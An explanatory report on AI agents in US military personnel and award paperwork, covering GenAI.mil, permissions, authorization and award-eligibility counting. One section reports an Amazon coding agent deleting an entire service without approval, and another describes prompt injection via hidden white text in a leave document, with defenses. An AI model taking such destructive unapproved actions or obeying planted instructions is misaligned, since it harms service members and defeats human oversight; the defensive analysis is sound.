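# AI agents in military back-office work: awards, personnel and paperwork, and the assurance they need

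## Military paperwork and what an AI agent does with it

Back-office work is the administration of an armed force, including personnel records, awards, pay, leave, correspondence, reports and contract papers. Armed forces have automated parts of it for years with software that follows fixed rules. More recently, they have begun to use large language models (LLMs) and agents for some of it. An LLM learns from large amounts of text and produces text in response to instructions and documents. An agent is software in which an LLM carries out a task over several steps, using tools such as search, forms or databases.

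Most of the public evidence comes from the United States. The Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, opened GenAI.mil, a shared platform for commercial generative AI, in December 2025. The platform had almost 1.7 million users by the following July, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). It is harder to establish what those users do with it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, noted in 2025 that the Defense Department is exempt from the requirement that other federal agencies list their uses of AI in an inventory. Outsiders depend largely on announcements, the trade press and audits of the older paper process.

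### Who writes, checks and signs

A US Army battalion usually has several hundred soldiers, and its personnel section is called the S-1. The S-1 handles awards, leave, evaluations and "flags", which block favourable actions such as promotion while a soldier is, for example, under investigation. It writes little of this paperwork itself. Someone who knows the soldier's work writes the award justification or the evaluation, and the soldier requests the leave. The S-1 checks the papers, returns the incomplete ones and sends the rest to whoever can sign them. For an award, that is the approval authority, the officer or official with the legal power to decide it.

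Under the Department of the Army's *Evaluation Reporting System* (2025), a pamphlet of more than 180 pages, an evaluation needs a rater to assess performance and a senior rater to assess potential, sometimes with an intermediate rater between them. The finished report then goes to Army headquarters, which can reject it.

A Navy sailor who moves or re-enlists gives the documents to the command's pay and personnel administrator, who submits them to a Transaction Service Center, which makes the pay change. The Navy aims to have one administrator for every 200 sailors, according to MyNavy HR's *A Commanding Officer's Guide to Navy Pay and Personnel Administration* (2025). A separate Regional Support Center trains the administrators and answers their questions. When a sailor reports to a new command, the administrator must send the papers in within one business day for the Transaction Service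 Center to meet its four-day processing time. Sailors can request leave themselves online.

Much of the delay in this paperwork is waiting between desks. A Marine Corps end-of-tour medal normally needs two to four levels of endorsement, each taking 7 to 21 days, according to Semper Admin Portal's *End-of-Tour Awards Timing*. That is two to twelve weeks, not counting the approval authority's backlog. A packet with a missing attachment goes back to the person who started it.

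Moving expenses are one of the few areas where paperwork delays have been measured. GAO's *Military Compensation* (2025) found that 40,798 of the 586,417 reimbursements the Army processed in fiscal years 2021 to 2023, or 7 percent, took longer than the 30-day standard. The Marine Corps missed its stricter target of ten business days in 9.7 percent of cases, but only 0.6 percent took longer than 30 days. Officials in both services cited the number of offices involved and the need for extra staff in summer as reasons for delays. GAO also noted that neither service had a single office responsible for resolving them.

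Centralising the work has not reliably prevented backlogs. The Navy moved its pay transactions into service centers but still developed a backlog, which grew when a fuel spill in Hawaii brought a surge of urgent family cases. Federal News Network reported nearly 3,500 relocation transactions more than 30 days old and over 4,200 outstanding separation and retirement packages. In a U.S. Pacific Fleet release, the rear admiral in charge called the backlog "completely unacceptable". The Navy did clear its backlogs with the help of a new case-tracking system, according to MilitarySpot's *Navy Making It Easier for Sailors to Get Paid* (2024).

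New software brings its own delays. According to Valentine (2026) in *A New Digital Frontline*, the Army replaced more than 200 older personnel and pay systems with the Integrated Personnel and Pay System (IPPS-A) in 2023. In its assessment, *Integrated Personnel and Pay System*, the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) found the system effective for most personnel tasks. But the office also reported that between 4,000 and 5,000 help-desk tickets affecting pay were open at any given time from February 2024 to May 2025, and that users rated the system's usability as marginal.

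In *IPPS-A Promises the World, But Access is Limited*, Gilligan, Huntoon and Leonard (2026) describe running the S-1 of a reserve battalion that supported ten companies on two continents. Some of the companies belonged to other components of the Army, and the team could not see their soldiers in IPPS-A. Halfway through a nine-month mobilization, it was preparing to process nearly 500 end-of-tour awards by email. The team then obtained a permission called World Access, which lets a personnel clerk view and act on the record of anyone in the Army, and was able to process the awards normally in IPPS-A.

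This case shows why a vendor's promise of faster paperwork may not mean faster approval. An LLM could have drafted all 500 citations in an afternoon, but none would have been any closer to a signature. The permission that solved the problem is a significant one to give anybody, and Gilligan and colleagues accept that the Army has reason to grant it with care.

### From fixed rules to agents

Fixed-rule software is the oldest of the three kinds of automation in these offices. A common form is robotic process automation (RPA), in which a "bot" repeats a clerk's clicks and keystrokes to search for and copy data, without interpreting it. *DFAS robotics program thriving* (Lawson, 2021) reports that the Defense Finance and Accounting Service, which pays the US forces, started with RPA in January 2019 and put 12 bots to work in fiscal 2020. According to Lawson, a bot succeeds only if developers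 know every click in the process, the process has very few deviations, and the underlying systems stay stable, since a change every six months is likely to break the bot.

The Air Force's reserve personnel center in Colorado had a backlog of more than 50,000 evaluations. From autumn 2018, it used a program to compare the social security number on each evaluation with the personnel database and check that the closing date fitted the person's rank and cycle. If everything matched, the program filed the evaluation in the permanent record. Simms reported in *Automated system combats Guard and Reserve evaluation backlog* that about 20 percent of evaluations went through automatically and that the programmer hoped to reach 80 percent. The program could not read Word files or photographs, or judge whether the comments about the person were apt or even permitted.

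By 2020 the department wanted to go further. AI.mil's list of projects from that May, *Business Process Transformation Mission Delivery* (2020), compares existing processes with the intended ones. Staff were spending five minutes checking each of about 41,000 forms for compliance, roughly 3,400 hours in all, and a rule-based system was meant to save 1,300 of those hours. Air Force memos took up to 15 minutes to review at every level of command, and the plan was to halve the time spent on correspondence. These were goals, and the list does not include later measurements of whether they were met.

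The limits of fixed rules were clearest in Army accounting. Bots could resolve simple mismatches between transactions, but complex ones still needed a person, sometimes for hours. The department's AI center therefore set out to combine bots with machine-learning models that would learn to resolve the harder errors, as Route Fifty's *DOD pushing RPA to the next level* (2020) described. The department thus wanted to automate judgement as well as keystrokes before GenAI.mil existed. LLMs added the ability to work with ordinary prose, which makes up most of an award justification or an evaluation.

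An LLM that drafts on request is the second kind. A sergeant pastes in notes on a subordinate's year, asks for three sentences in the style of an evaluation, corrects the reply and copies it into the form, so no record changes until the sergeant changes it. GenAI.mil offered roughly this at its launch, when it gave staff a government version of Google's Gemini for writing, research and formatting. *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025) reported that the tool came with a reminder to double-check everything it produced.

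An agent writes text and then does something with it. GAO makes about the same distinction in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), where agents create content but also "operate autonomously to accomplish complex tasks". Suppose a soldier emails to ask for ten days off in June, and the unit has an agent for leave requests.

1. **Instruction.** The agent starts with standing directions from whoever built it, plus the soldier's email.
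2. **Retrieval.** The LLM generates a query for the soldier's leave balance. Ordinary software around the model runs the query and adds the answer to the text that the model is working from.
3. **Tool use.** With the balance now in that text, the LLM generates the entries for the leave form, and the software writes them in.
4. **Output.** The form goes to the supervisor's queue with a short note.

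Real agents repeat the middle steps of this loop many times. TechTarget's *What are AI agents* adds a planning stage, in which the agent breaks the goal into smaller tasks before acting on them. The important difference from a bot is that no programmer has written the sequence in advance. At each turn, the model generates the next step from everything gathered so far. An agent can therefore handle a rambling email that would stop a bot, but its builder cannot list beforehand everything it might do. If the agent retrieves the wrong soldier's balance in the second step, it enters that balance in the form in the third.

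Many products called agents do much less than this. In March 2026 the Department of War added Agent Designer to GenAI.mil. Staff use the tool to build agents by describing them in ordinary language. The department's *Launch of Agent Designer* calls the results "custom AI assistants". It promises multi-step tasks, but its examples are after-action reports, memos made from images, and apps for analysing financial data. The first two are drafting, and a person still has to send the document on. Kelly (2026), writing for Google, which makes the tool, also describes agents that "support" unclassified work. The Salesforce agents covered in August in *Pentagon ready to deploy Salesforce AI agents for admin tasks* (Terrill, 2026) were at least announced as autonomous, and Salesforce says the Army's Human Resources Command has approved them for work with sensitive information.

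An AI tool is an agent in the full sense if, once someone starts it, it moves a form along or changes a record without further human action. A drafting assistant only leaves a document on a screen.

### What "low-risk" means here

There are decent reasons to call administrative work low-risk and to use AI agents there first. The information is unclassified, a clerk can correct a wrong entry, and a person signs before a decision takes effect, so the label seems right for a routine memo. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that Defense Department strategy keeps decisions with military leaders and authorized staff, and suggests that some administrative tasks may be easier to automate than combat ones.

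Unclassified personnel records can still contain information that nobody would want leaked, and GenAI.mil is approved to handle controlled unclassified information, which includes personal data. Errors can be corrected, but this takes time, and the service member bears the consequences in the meantime. *Navy Pay Delays Have Forced Some Sailors to Take Out Loans* (2021) describes a sailor who went three months without pay after an enlistment extension and a pay error. Although the command worked on the case daily, the sailor used up all savings, and a relief society delivered a $2,500 check. GAO's review of moving expenses cites an independent committee that linked the financial stress from such late payments to suicide risk.

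Evaluations are harder still to correct. They are the Army's primary source of information for managing the careers of its officers and sergeants. A soldier can appeal a bad evaluation but has to build the case, often with statements from third parties, and a promotion board that has already met will have read the wrong version. Faulty software alone can cause this kind of harm. Air Force Times reported in *Air Force still struggling to launch working performance review system* (2022) that some feared the troubled launch of a new evaluation system would hurt airmen who rely on those reports for jobs and promotion.

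The signature is the strongest of the three safeguards, but it protects only against errors the signer checks for. The reserve personnel center put correctly formatted evaluations into the permanent record without further review, so any improper sentence the unit had overlooked went in too.

The paper process was already error-prone. *Travel Pay Army*, a page of official payment statistics, gives an accuracy rate of 88.8 percent for Army travel pay in fiscal 2025, down from 91.4 percent the year before. Two decades earlier, GAO found pay problems in 450 of the 481 cases it examined of mobilized National Guard soldiers. One sergeant came under enemy fire on a four-day trip to deliver pay records and get errors corrected. An agent that makes mistakes may still make fewer than the process it replaces, but finding out requires measuring both.

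The label describes the subject of the work, but much of the risk comes from what the software is allowed to do. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that risks to people rise as users cede more control to the system. On that view, an assistant that drafts a pay enquiry and an agent that can alter the pay record belong in different categories, even if the same S-1 office uses both.

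Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system does what it should within stated limits. The leave agent's limits might be that it handles only ordinary leave for one company and never approves a request. The evidence would include how often it finds the correct leave balance in cases where a clerk already knows the answer.

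## How agents are built, authorised and given access to records

A clerk in a battalion's S-1 can now build an agent on GenAI.mil without a programmer, and the Defense Department has already cleared the platform for sensitive unclassified information. That is largely why so many agents were built there so quickly. It also means that the clerk may be the only person who has checked whether an agent gives correct answers.

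### From a description to a shared agent

Suppose the clerk wants help with leave requests, many of which arrive incomplete. In Agent Designer, the clerk types a description of the job: read the request, compare it with the unit's leave policy, list what is missing and draft a reply to the soldier. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks*, tools of this kind prompt the user to work out what the agent should accomplish, and then the tool writes the code.

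Next, the clerk attaches the leave policy and a correctly completed form. GenAI.mil offers retrieval-augmented generation from users' documents, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). The software searches the attached files for passages relevant to the request. The model does not permanently learn the policy, and if the clerk attaches last year's version, the agent will apply last year's rules. A central library may reduce that problem. In June 2026 the department's Chief Digital and AI Office began moving GAMECHANGER, a search tool with more than 50,000 defence policy documents, into GenAI.mil, according to CDAO (2026). A battalion's own leave policy would probably still have to come from the battalion.

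The clerk then tests the agent. Google says builders can inspect, test and approve a workflow in Agent Designer, as Kelly notes. For the leave agent, the clerk might paste in some old requests and read the replies. If the clerk tries only five tidy requests, the test will show little about how the agent handles a rambling one.

Finally, the clerk shares the agent. The Department of War advertised at the launch that staff could share agents with their teams "for immediate deployment". Within a day, one clerk's shortcut can therefore become the way the whole section handles leave. The clerk, who knows which requests the agent handles badly, may move to another post within a year or two and leave the agent behind.

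Staff can use ready-made agents as well as build their own. Engadget's *Google to Provide Pentagon with Gemini-powered AI agents* reported that Google was supplying eight ready-made agents for jobs such as summarising meeting notes, building budgets and checking proposed actions against the national defence strategy. Kelly (2026), in *Gemini for Government*, listed Google's suggestions for custom agents, which include drafting award submissions and breaking a project into a checklist. Since the end of August, staff have also been able to use versions of ChatGPT and Grok on the platform. The ChatGPT version lets them make "custom GPTs" for repeatable work, and Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, gives filling out travel forms as an example.

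So far the clerk's leave agent can only draft text, because nobody has connected it to the personnel system. The most popular agents on GenAI.mil also seem to be limited to drafting. An official told Breaking Defense that they include agents for writing after-action reports and staff estimates, which set out what an operation would require. A person is supposed to review each draft before submitting it.

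In Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026), the department's chief data officer, Gavin Kliger, described a move from a chat window to a platform that "can run tasks on its own". Google also markets Agent Designer as a way to build agents that start on a schedule or when an event triggers them. Google is describing its public-sector product in general, and GenAI.mil may not have every function switched on. A leave agent that started whenever a request arrived would have no user watching it.

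### How many agents, and how much use

The same official told Breaking Defense that by mid-April 2026, about five weeks after the launch, staff had built over 103,000 agents and used them in more than 1.1 million sessions. The rate at that point was about 180,000 sessions a week. A session is one use of one agent by one user.

These figures work out at about 11 sessions per agent. Since a popular agent can account for thousands of sessions a week, a large share of the others must have had very little use, and some were probably experiments that their builders never opened again. The total also implies an average of over 200,000 sessions a week since the launch, more than the rate in mid-April, so use may have peaked early, while people were trying the new tool.

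Also, only a minority of GenAI.mil users used agents. The platform had more than 1.2 million users that month, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). Even if each agent session in a week had come from a different person, only about 15 percent of users would have used an agent that week. The rest were using the platform to chat and draft, or had stopped using it.

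Later counts of agents are vaguer. In late June, CDAO referred to "hundreds of thousands" of them. Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, an undated, Google-sponsored page, gives more than half a million. This vendor's figure covers agents deployed since the launch, so it does not show how many are still in use.

The number of people using GenAI.mil depends on how officials define a user. In June the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said that 1.5 million people were "using AI every day" (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026). Three months later a deputy undersecretary, James Mazol, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil and that about half a million seemed to use generative AI nearly every day (Harper, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*,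 2026). If Mazol was right, Michael had probably counted everyone who had ever logged in. That same week, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly figure of over 2 million, which is inconsistent with a total of 1.7 million unless the two officials were counting different things. Mazol's figures are the most useful because they separate people who have tried the platform from people who rely on it.

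Training lagged far behind use. By March, the platform had 1.2 million users, but only 26,000 people, or about 2 percent of that number, had completed AI training since it opened, according to Engadget, citing Bloomberg. Future sessions were fully booked. In June, Michael said that 50,000 had signed up and that there was still a waiting list, but sign-ups do not show how many finished. *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, an Air Force Personnel Center notice, says the department now offers free live and on-demand courses. It also repeats Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's original instruction that every member of the department log in, learn the tool and start using it in their work "immediately". Most people who followed that instruction evidently did so before they had any training.

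None of these numbers measures quality. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use*, wrote of the June announcement that fewer than half of the department's employees were using the tools and that it was still unclear whether the resulting work was any good.

### What the authorization covers

Officials asked about the safety of these agents tend to point to the platform's authorization to operate. *Security authorization to operate*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, defines this as a senior official's decision to let a system run and to "explicitly accept the risk", based on an agreed set of security controls. These typically cover who can log in, how the system encrypts data, where it stores them and how administrators would detect an intruder. According to NIST (2021), the official must also consider privacy and supply-chain risks, and a senior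 privacy official must review the authorization papers for any system that processes personal information.

The Defense Department also has a scale for cloud services. Its cloud security guide (DoD, 2025) assigns Impact Level 2 to unclassified information that needs no special control and Level 4 to controlled unclassified information, which includes most personnel records. Level 5 (IL5) covers controlled unclassified information and unclassified national security systems, and Level 6 covers information classified up to Secret. According to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 5 (IL5)*, the Defense Information Systems Agency maintains the guide, and the department uses it to assess a cloud service's "security posture" before letting the provider host military work.

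GenAI.mil's agents are authorized to operate at IL5. The official who spoke to Breaking Defense rightly said this shows the system "meets rigorous security controls" for handling the department's information. This matters a great deal to a personnel office because, without the authorization, a clerk who pasted a soldier's medical note into a chatbot would be sending it to a commercial service with no such assurance.

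But the authorization covers data protection. The leave agent could misread the policy and reply that a soldier with two days of leave left can take twelve, even if the data stayed in the approved cloud, only authorised people saw them, and every security control worked. An IL5 authorization does not measure how often the leave agent is wrong, and the officials who granted it had probably never heard of the agent.

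The department could not plausibly review each agent individually. Its authorization process can take as long as two years, its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times*. Staff built 103,000 agents in about five weeks. They could do this only because the agents run under an existing authorization, much as a new spreadsheet needs no security review of its own if the office has already approved the spreadsheet software. This is a sensible way to handle security, but it leaves whoever built or uses an agent to check its accuracy. Although the department has a test team working on the reliability of AI workflows, the team can hardly examine agents as fast as staff create them.

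The authorization process may soon depend partly on AI. Stanley said the department was piloting agents to write some of the compliance documents, which people now type out at great length. This could remove a lot of tedious work, but the senior official who accepts the risk would then be relying partly on LLM-generated text, so somebody would need to check that the controls in the document exist in the system.

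### VECTOR

An Army case from February 2026, shortly before Agent Designer appeared, shows how far a tool can spread before anyone has checked its claims. A message began circulating among soldiers about an AI application that would "revolutionize" talent management. The application, VECTOR, ran on Army Vantage, an official data platform made by Palantir. DefenseScoop's *Meet VECTOR* set out what the message promised:

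- VECTOR would help soldiers write evaluations, using the Army's own regulations and guidance on the subject.
- It would build a profile of a soldier from rank, speciality, position and unspecified "board data".
- By analysing past promotion boards and their scoring, it would give soldiers an idea of how they compared with their peers.
- It would protect personal information, keep each user's session separate and use only anonymous, aggregated statistics about the boards.

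Within days VECTOR was offline because the Army had suspended it for a "compliance review". An Army spokesperson, Cynthia Smith, confirmed that a single non-commissioned officer had made the tool without official Army approval. Smith said the soldier wanted to help others better understand the personnel process. She also denied that VECTOR had access to "historic, sensitive data", which contradicted the most striking claim in the message. She would not say whether the rest of the description was accurate or how widely the tool had spread.

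Carlton Haelig, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, argued that VECTOR was an experiment not ready for release if it had no historical data, and that if it did have the data, the first question was how an unapproved program had obtained them. He still considered the episode fairly minor because the task was administrative, and even saw it as a sign of a "healthy ecosystem".

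The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, later gave a more favourable account in DefenseScoop's *An 82nd Airborne unit built its own AI tools*. He said VECTOR was an example of the innovation the Army wanted. It had gone offline "briefly", he said, so that the Army could make sure it met all security and governance requirements, which was standard practice for newly developed capabilities.

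The two accounts are compatible, but Garciga's omits the problem of timing. Even if this review was standard for new tools, it came after soldiers had started hearing about the tool, and it would have been more useful before then. A review of security and governance also might not have examined whether the comparisons with peers were meaningful. If Smith was right about the data, VECTOR had no records of past boards on which to base them. An LLM can produce a confident assessment of a sergeant's chances without such records, and a sergeant who believed it might turn down a demanding post that a real board would have rewarded.

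The U.S. Army memorandum *Army Data Modernization and Centralization to Vantage* (2025) requires a data steward to approve AI data products nominated for the Vantage platform. Building an application was much easier, since military personnel and civilian staff with an identity card and a cyber awareness certificate could get basic access to Vantage and create their own.

Garciga compared the Army's approach to a "safe playground" with a fence and cameras. Technical guardrails, Garciga said, usually catch people who try things they should not, such as intelligence work on a platform not ready for it. Software can detect that kind of misuse because the data or the function is off limits, but a made-up promotion forecast uses permitted functions and looks like any other paragraph.

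There is still a good case for letting soldiers experiment. Garciga praised an intelligence battalion in the 82nd Airborne Division whose maintenance officer, Warrant Officer Charles Davis, had built tools to combine the unit's personnel, equipment and property data. "No one told me I couldn't," Davis said. Unit leaders say the tools cut monotonous staff work and give commanders a live picture of how deployable the battalion is. Davis works in the unit and would presumably notice if that picture were badly wrong, whereas someone on another post who tried VECTOR after seeing the message had no such way to catch errors. A ban would not have kept AI out of evaluations either. A first sergeant told DefenseScoop it would be "naive" to think that sergeants and officers were not already using it to write them.

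### Permissions

Before the leave agent can do more than draft, someone has to connect it to the personnel system and decide what it may see and what it may change.

Reading and writing are separate permissions. An agent with permission to read can fetch a leave balance, and if it fetches the wrong one, the clerk gets a bad draft. An agent with permission to write can enter the request in the form or alter the balance, and other systems may act on the change before anyone notices. Reading mistakes are generally easier to contain, although an agent that can open every record can also disclose any of them. Among agents that can write, one that can only save a draft entry for a supervisor is much safer than one that can approve the entry.

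The system also has to identify the person the agent is acting for. One method is to run the agent under its user's identity, so that it can open only what that user can open. This works well for an ordinary clerk but less well for somebody with World Access, because the agent could then act on the record of anyone in the Army.

The other method gives the agent an account of its own. This is convenient for an agent that runs overnight with no user present, but it can let users get around access rules. A private who has no right to open a colleague's record could ask for it through an agent that has that right. To prevent this, the software has to check the user's rights as well as the agent's at every retrieval. Sharing an agent can also expose records, though on a smaller scale. If the clerk who built it attached a roster with social security numbers, a colleague who uses the agent may be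 able to extract them, depending on how the platform handles attachments.

Security engineers usually apply least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. The leave agent might be allowed to read one company's leave balances and create draft leave forms, but not to see medical or disciplinary records, or to approve or delete anything. The personnel system or the software around the model should enforce these limits, because the model may fail to follow a written instruction never to delete records.

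Reviewers need logs to find out what happened. A useful log would show who started the agent, which records it opened, what it changed and who confirmed the change. It should also distinguish the agent's actions from the clerk's. If both appear under the clerk's name, nobody can tell whether a wrong entry was the clerk's typing mistake or one of two hundred identical errors by the agent.

A reported failure at Amazon shows why these details matter. Breaking Defense, citing the Financial Times, says engineers used Kiro, an Amazon coding agent, to upgrade a service. Kiro deleted the whole service to rebuild it, without asking for a person's approval, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon blamed user error rather than the AI, saying staff had set up access controls wrongly.

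According to the newspaper, an agent took a drastic step that no sensible engineer would have ordered, while Amazon says a person had left the agent able to take it. The disagreement hardly matters for anyone connecting an agent to personnel records, because both accounts suggest making deletion impossible without a separate approval. A comparable mistake in an S-1 would be an agent correcting a duplicate leave entry by deleting both entries and creating a new one, which would lose the supervisor's approval.

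An agent with write access, unlike a web browser, can go on to edit a pay record after its user has closed the window. Pentagon leaders have sometimes made the problem sound simpler than this. Asked about the risks in June, Michael compared GenAI.mil to a web browser, which staff could also misuse and for which the department also has policies: "It's not that different." The comparison is reasonable for a chatbot, where the main worry is what a person types into it, but it fits an agent with write access poorly.

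### Instructions hidden in documents

In a prompt injection attack, text in a document makes an agent use its own permissions for the attacker. This is possible because an LLM receives its instructions and the documents it is working on as one run of text. Developers train models to give priority to the real instructions, but there is no firm boundary between instructions and documents, so a model can treat a sentence in a document as a command.

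Suppose a soldier attaches a PDF to a leave request. A line at the foot of the page, in white type on a white background, states that the commander has already approved the request and that the agent should mark it complete. The clerk can't see the line, but the software that extracts the text for the model includes it, and the model may then mark the request complete.

The harm an instruction hidden in a document can do depends on the agent's permissions. If the agent only drafts, the clerk gets a misleading note and may catch it, but an agent that can write to the personnel system will make a false entry. The risk is greatest when an agent reads documents from outside, can open other people's records and can send messages. A hidden line could then direct it to look up a list of soldiers and include their details in its reply.

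Personnel offices are rather exposed to this because their job is handling other people's documents. Papers arrive from soldiers, relatives, landlords, moving companies and courts. IL5 authorization does little to help, since the file comes from a legitimate user through an approved channel. Hostile text can also come from the web. GenAI.mil offers what CDO Magazine calls "secure web grounding", in which the model draws on web pages, and anyone can write a web page. The security measures around that feature presumably screen out some hostile text but are unlikely to catch all of it.

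Several safeguards limit the damage. Software can strip out hidden text before the model processes a document, or turn the page into an image and read only what a person could see. Filters can look for phrases that resemble commands, though an attacker can reword them. A stronger method is to separate reading from acting. One model reads the soldier's document and can only fill in fixed fields, such as name, dates and type of leave. Ordinary software then checks those fields against the personnel system and creates the draft form. Hidden text might still put a wrong date in a field, but it cannot make the agent open another record or send a message, because the model that reads the document has no tools.

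The remaining protection is a supervisor who confirms each change. The confirmation screen has to show the change itself, because the hidden line may also have influenced the agent's summary. The supervisor should see the soldier's original request next to the dates about to go into the record, with the leave balance taken directly from the personnel system.

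## Processing a military award with an agent

Some military awards recognise time served with a good record. The Army Good Conduct Medal, for example, normally requires three years of continuous active service as an enlisted soldier. Others, such as the Army Commendation Medal, recognise what a person did, and someone has to judge whether it merits the award. Checking eligibility for time-in-service awards is mostly counting, which ordinary software does well. Merit awards depend on a written argument, and an LLM can write a persuasive one whether or not the facts support it.

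Both kinds of award go through roughly the same steps. Someone finds out who is eligible, collects the evidence, drafts a justification and a citation (the short text for the certificate and the ceremony), checks the packet against the regulation and sends it up the chain of command. The approval authority decides, and a clerk or a computer enters the result in the soldier's record. Time-in-service awards need little drafting, so most of the work is finding out who is eligible.

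### Finding who is eligible

This step takes the award criteria and the service records of everyone in the unit, and should produce a list of names. A missed case is a soldier who met the criteria but is not on the list, and a wrongly included case is one who is on the list but did not meet them. A commander reading the list may spot a name that does not belong, but probably won't notice one that is missing.

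Clerks also overlook eligible soldiers. ABCMR's *Record of Proceedings* describes a case in which the Army's board for correcting records added a Good Conduct Medal to the file of a veteran who had served from March 1955 to March 1957. The medal normally requires three years of service, but under the Department of the Army's *Military Awards* (2024), a first medal can go to someone who leaves after more than one year, if the service ended after June 1950. A program that checked only for three years of service would also have missed this veteran.

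The Oklahoma National Guard announced a tool for this step in June 2026. Jones (2026), in *Oklahoma Citizen-Soldier harnesses AI to save thousands of hours of work*, reported that the personnel officer of the Guard's Recruiting and Retention Battalion had wanted a faster way to find soldiers due time-in-service awards. Clerks had been opening each soldier's NGB-23A, the Guard's record of retirement points, and working out the qualifying years by hand. Staff Sergeant Herbert Hailey, an information technology specialist who had taken a Guard-hosted AI course, built a "widget" on Army Vantage that reads the digital NGB-23A, identifies the qualifying years and determines whether the soldier is eligible. The widget first covered the Oklahoma Good Conduct Medal, and the Guard plans to add two Army medals and the state's long-service ribbon.

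VECTOR, which ran on the same platform, apparently had no promotion-board records on which to base its comparisons. Hailey's widget at least reads the document a clerk would use. Jones gives no indication that the widget submits awards or changes records, so it is not an agent in the full sense.

It is also unclear what the AI does. Jones writes that Hailey used "advanced prompting" to develop the widget. An LLM may read each record and work out the answer, or Hailey may have used an LLM to write ordinary code that counts. Code makes the same mistake on every similar record, so a tester has a fair chance of finding it, whereas an LLM can get one record right and a nearly identical one wrong.

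All the savings in the announcement are estimates. Submitting every soldier in the battalion for one award would normally take about 483 hours, but Jones does not say how long the same job takes with the widget. That figure also includes submitting the awards, while the widget only finds who is eligible. Across the Oklahoma Guard, the projected saving is more than 20,400 hours for one award cycle, and more than 61,000 once the widget covers further awards.

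The largest figure looks the weakest. It is almost exactly three times 20,400, which suggests that somebody multiplied the saving from one award by three. If so, the estimate assumes that a clerk would reopen every record for each award, but a sensible clerk would check for all the awards at once. A photo caption also says the tool saves "hundreds of hours" per soldier, which must be a mistake if the whole battalion takes 483 hours.

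The announcement gives no error rate. One of the battalion's administrative sergeants, Lorelei Hubbard, said the widget ensures that soldiers receive "accurate, hard-earned recognition", but Jones reports no comparison with lists that clerks made by hand. The battalion could probably make that comparison fairly easily, since it must have records of old award rounds.

The good-record part of the test is harder to automate than the counting. In 2006, Oklahoma's statute, as published by Justia, offered a Good Conduct Ribbon for a continuous year of enlisted service with "exemplary behavior, efficiency, and fidelity". A conviction by a civil court or court-martial ruled out the year, as did more than six minor traffic violations. These details may have changed, because state law now lets the Adjutant General, the head of the state's Guard, set award rules by policy, according to Counsel Stack's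 *Rules and procedures for establishing and awarding medals* (2026).

If disqualifiers like the old ones, such as speeding tickets, still apply, a retirement-points record is not enough to determine who is eligible, because it is unlikely to include them. The widget would then list only people who had served long enough, and somebody would still have to check the other criteria.

### One soldier's record

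The Army Reserve Components Achievement Medal, one of the two Army medals Oklahoma plans to add, shows what the counting involves. It is for part-time soldiers in Guard and Reserve units. Under the 2024 edition of the regulation, a soldier needs three consecutive qualifying years, meaning retirement years in which the soldier earned at least 50 retirement points. Only service in a unit counts. If more than 24 hours pass between enlistments, the count restarts at zero, unless the soldier spent the gap in the Ready Reserve, whose members can still be called up.

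Sergeant Cole is an invented Oklahoma Guard soldier who let an enlistment run out in 2021 and came back six weeks later.

| Period | Status | Points | Qualifying years in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2019 to 31 May 2020 | Guard unit | 75 | 1 |
| 1 June 2020 to 31 May 2021 | Guard unit | 68 | 2 |
| 1 June to 14 July 2021 | Civilian | none | 0 |
| 15 July 2021 to 14 July 2022 | Guard unit | 71 | 1 |
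| 15 July 2022 to 14 July 2023 | Guard unit | 46 | 0 |
| 15 July 2023 to 14 July 2024 | Guard unit | 70 | 1 |
| 15 July 2024 to 14 July 2025 | Guard unit | 66 | 2 |
| 15 July 2025 to 14 July 2026 | Guard unit | 73 | 3 |

Cole qualifies for one medal, in July 2026. The first two years don't count because of the 44 days as a civilian, and the year after that break doesn't count because of the 46-point year. A hurried clerk might see that Cole has six years with at least 50 points, divide by three, and put Cole in for two medals.

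A short program can do this count:

1. Set the count to zero and take the periods in date order.
2. If the soldier was out of the military for more than 24 hours, set the count back to zero.
3. For each retirement year in a unit, add one if the soldier earned 50 points or more. Otherwise, set the count back to zero.
4. When the count reaches three, put the soldier on the commander's list and start again from zero.

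Fixed rules are better for this part of the job because the program gives the same answer every time, and a clerk who doubts it can follow the count down the column. A current LLM would probably get Cole's case right too, but it would cost more per record, and over several thousand records it would get some wrong and give a fluent explanation for each wrong answer.

The difficulty is the word "civilian" in the third row. If Cole had spent those 44 days in the Ready Reserve, there would have been no break. The first two years would have counted towards a medal in 2022, and Cole would now be due a second (ignoring a small shift in the year-end dates). The points record might be blank for those weeks, but a scanned discharge order could show Cole's status. An LLM can read the order and enter the status in a fixed field, a clerk can confirm the entry against the scan, and the program can do the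 counting.

The eligibility rules also have exceptions. A soldier called up for a year or more, other than for training, can receive the medal with only two of the three years completed. Soldiers in the full-time Active Guard Reserve cannot receive it, and the enlisted ones earn the Army Good Conduct Medal instead. Guard recruiters are often full-time, so in Hailey's battalion a soldier's duty status may matter more than the points. Each exception is easy to program once somebody knows about it, but a program that leaves one out will be wrong about every soldier that exception affects. The Army also issued a new edition of the regulation in July 2025, so any tool built on the 2024 criteria needs to be checked against the new edition.

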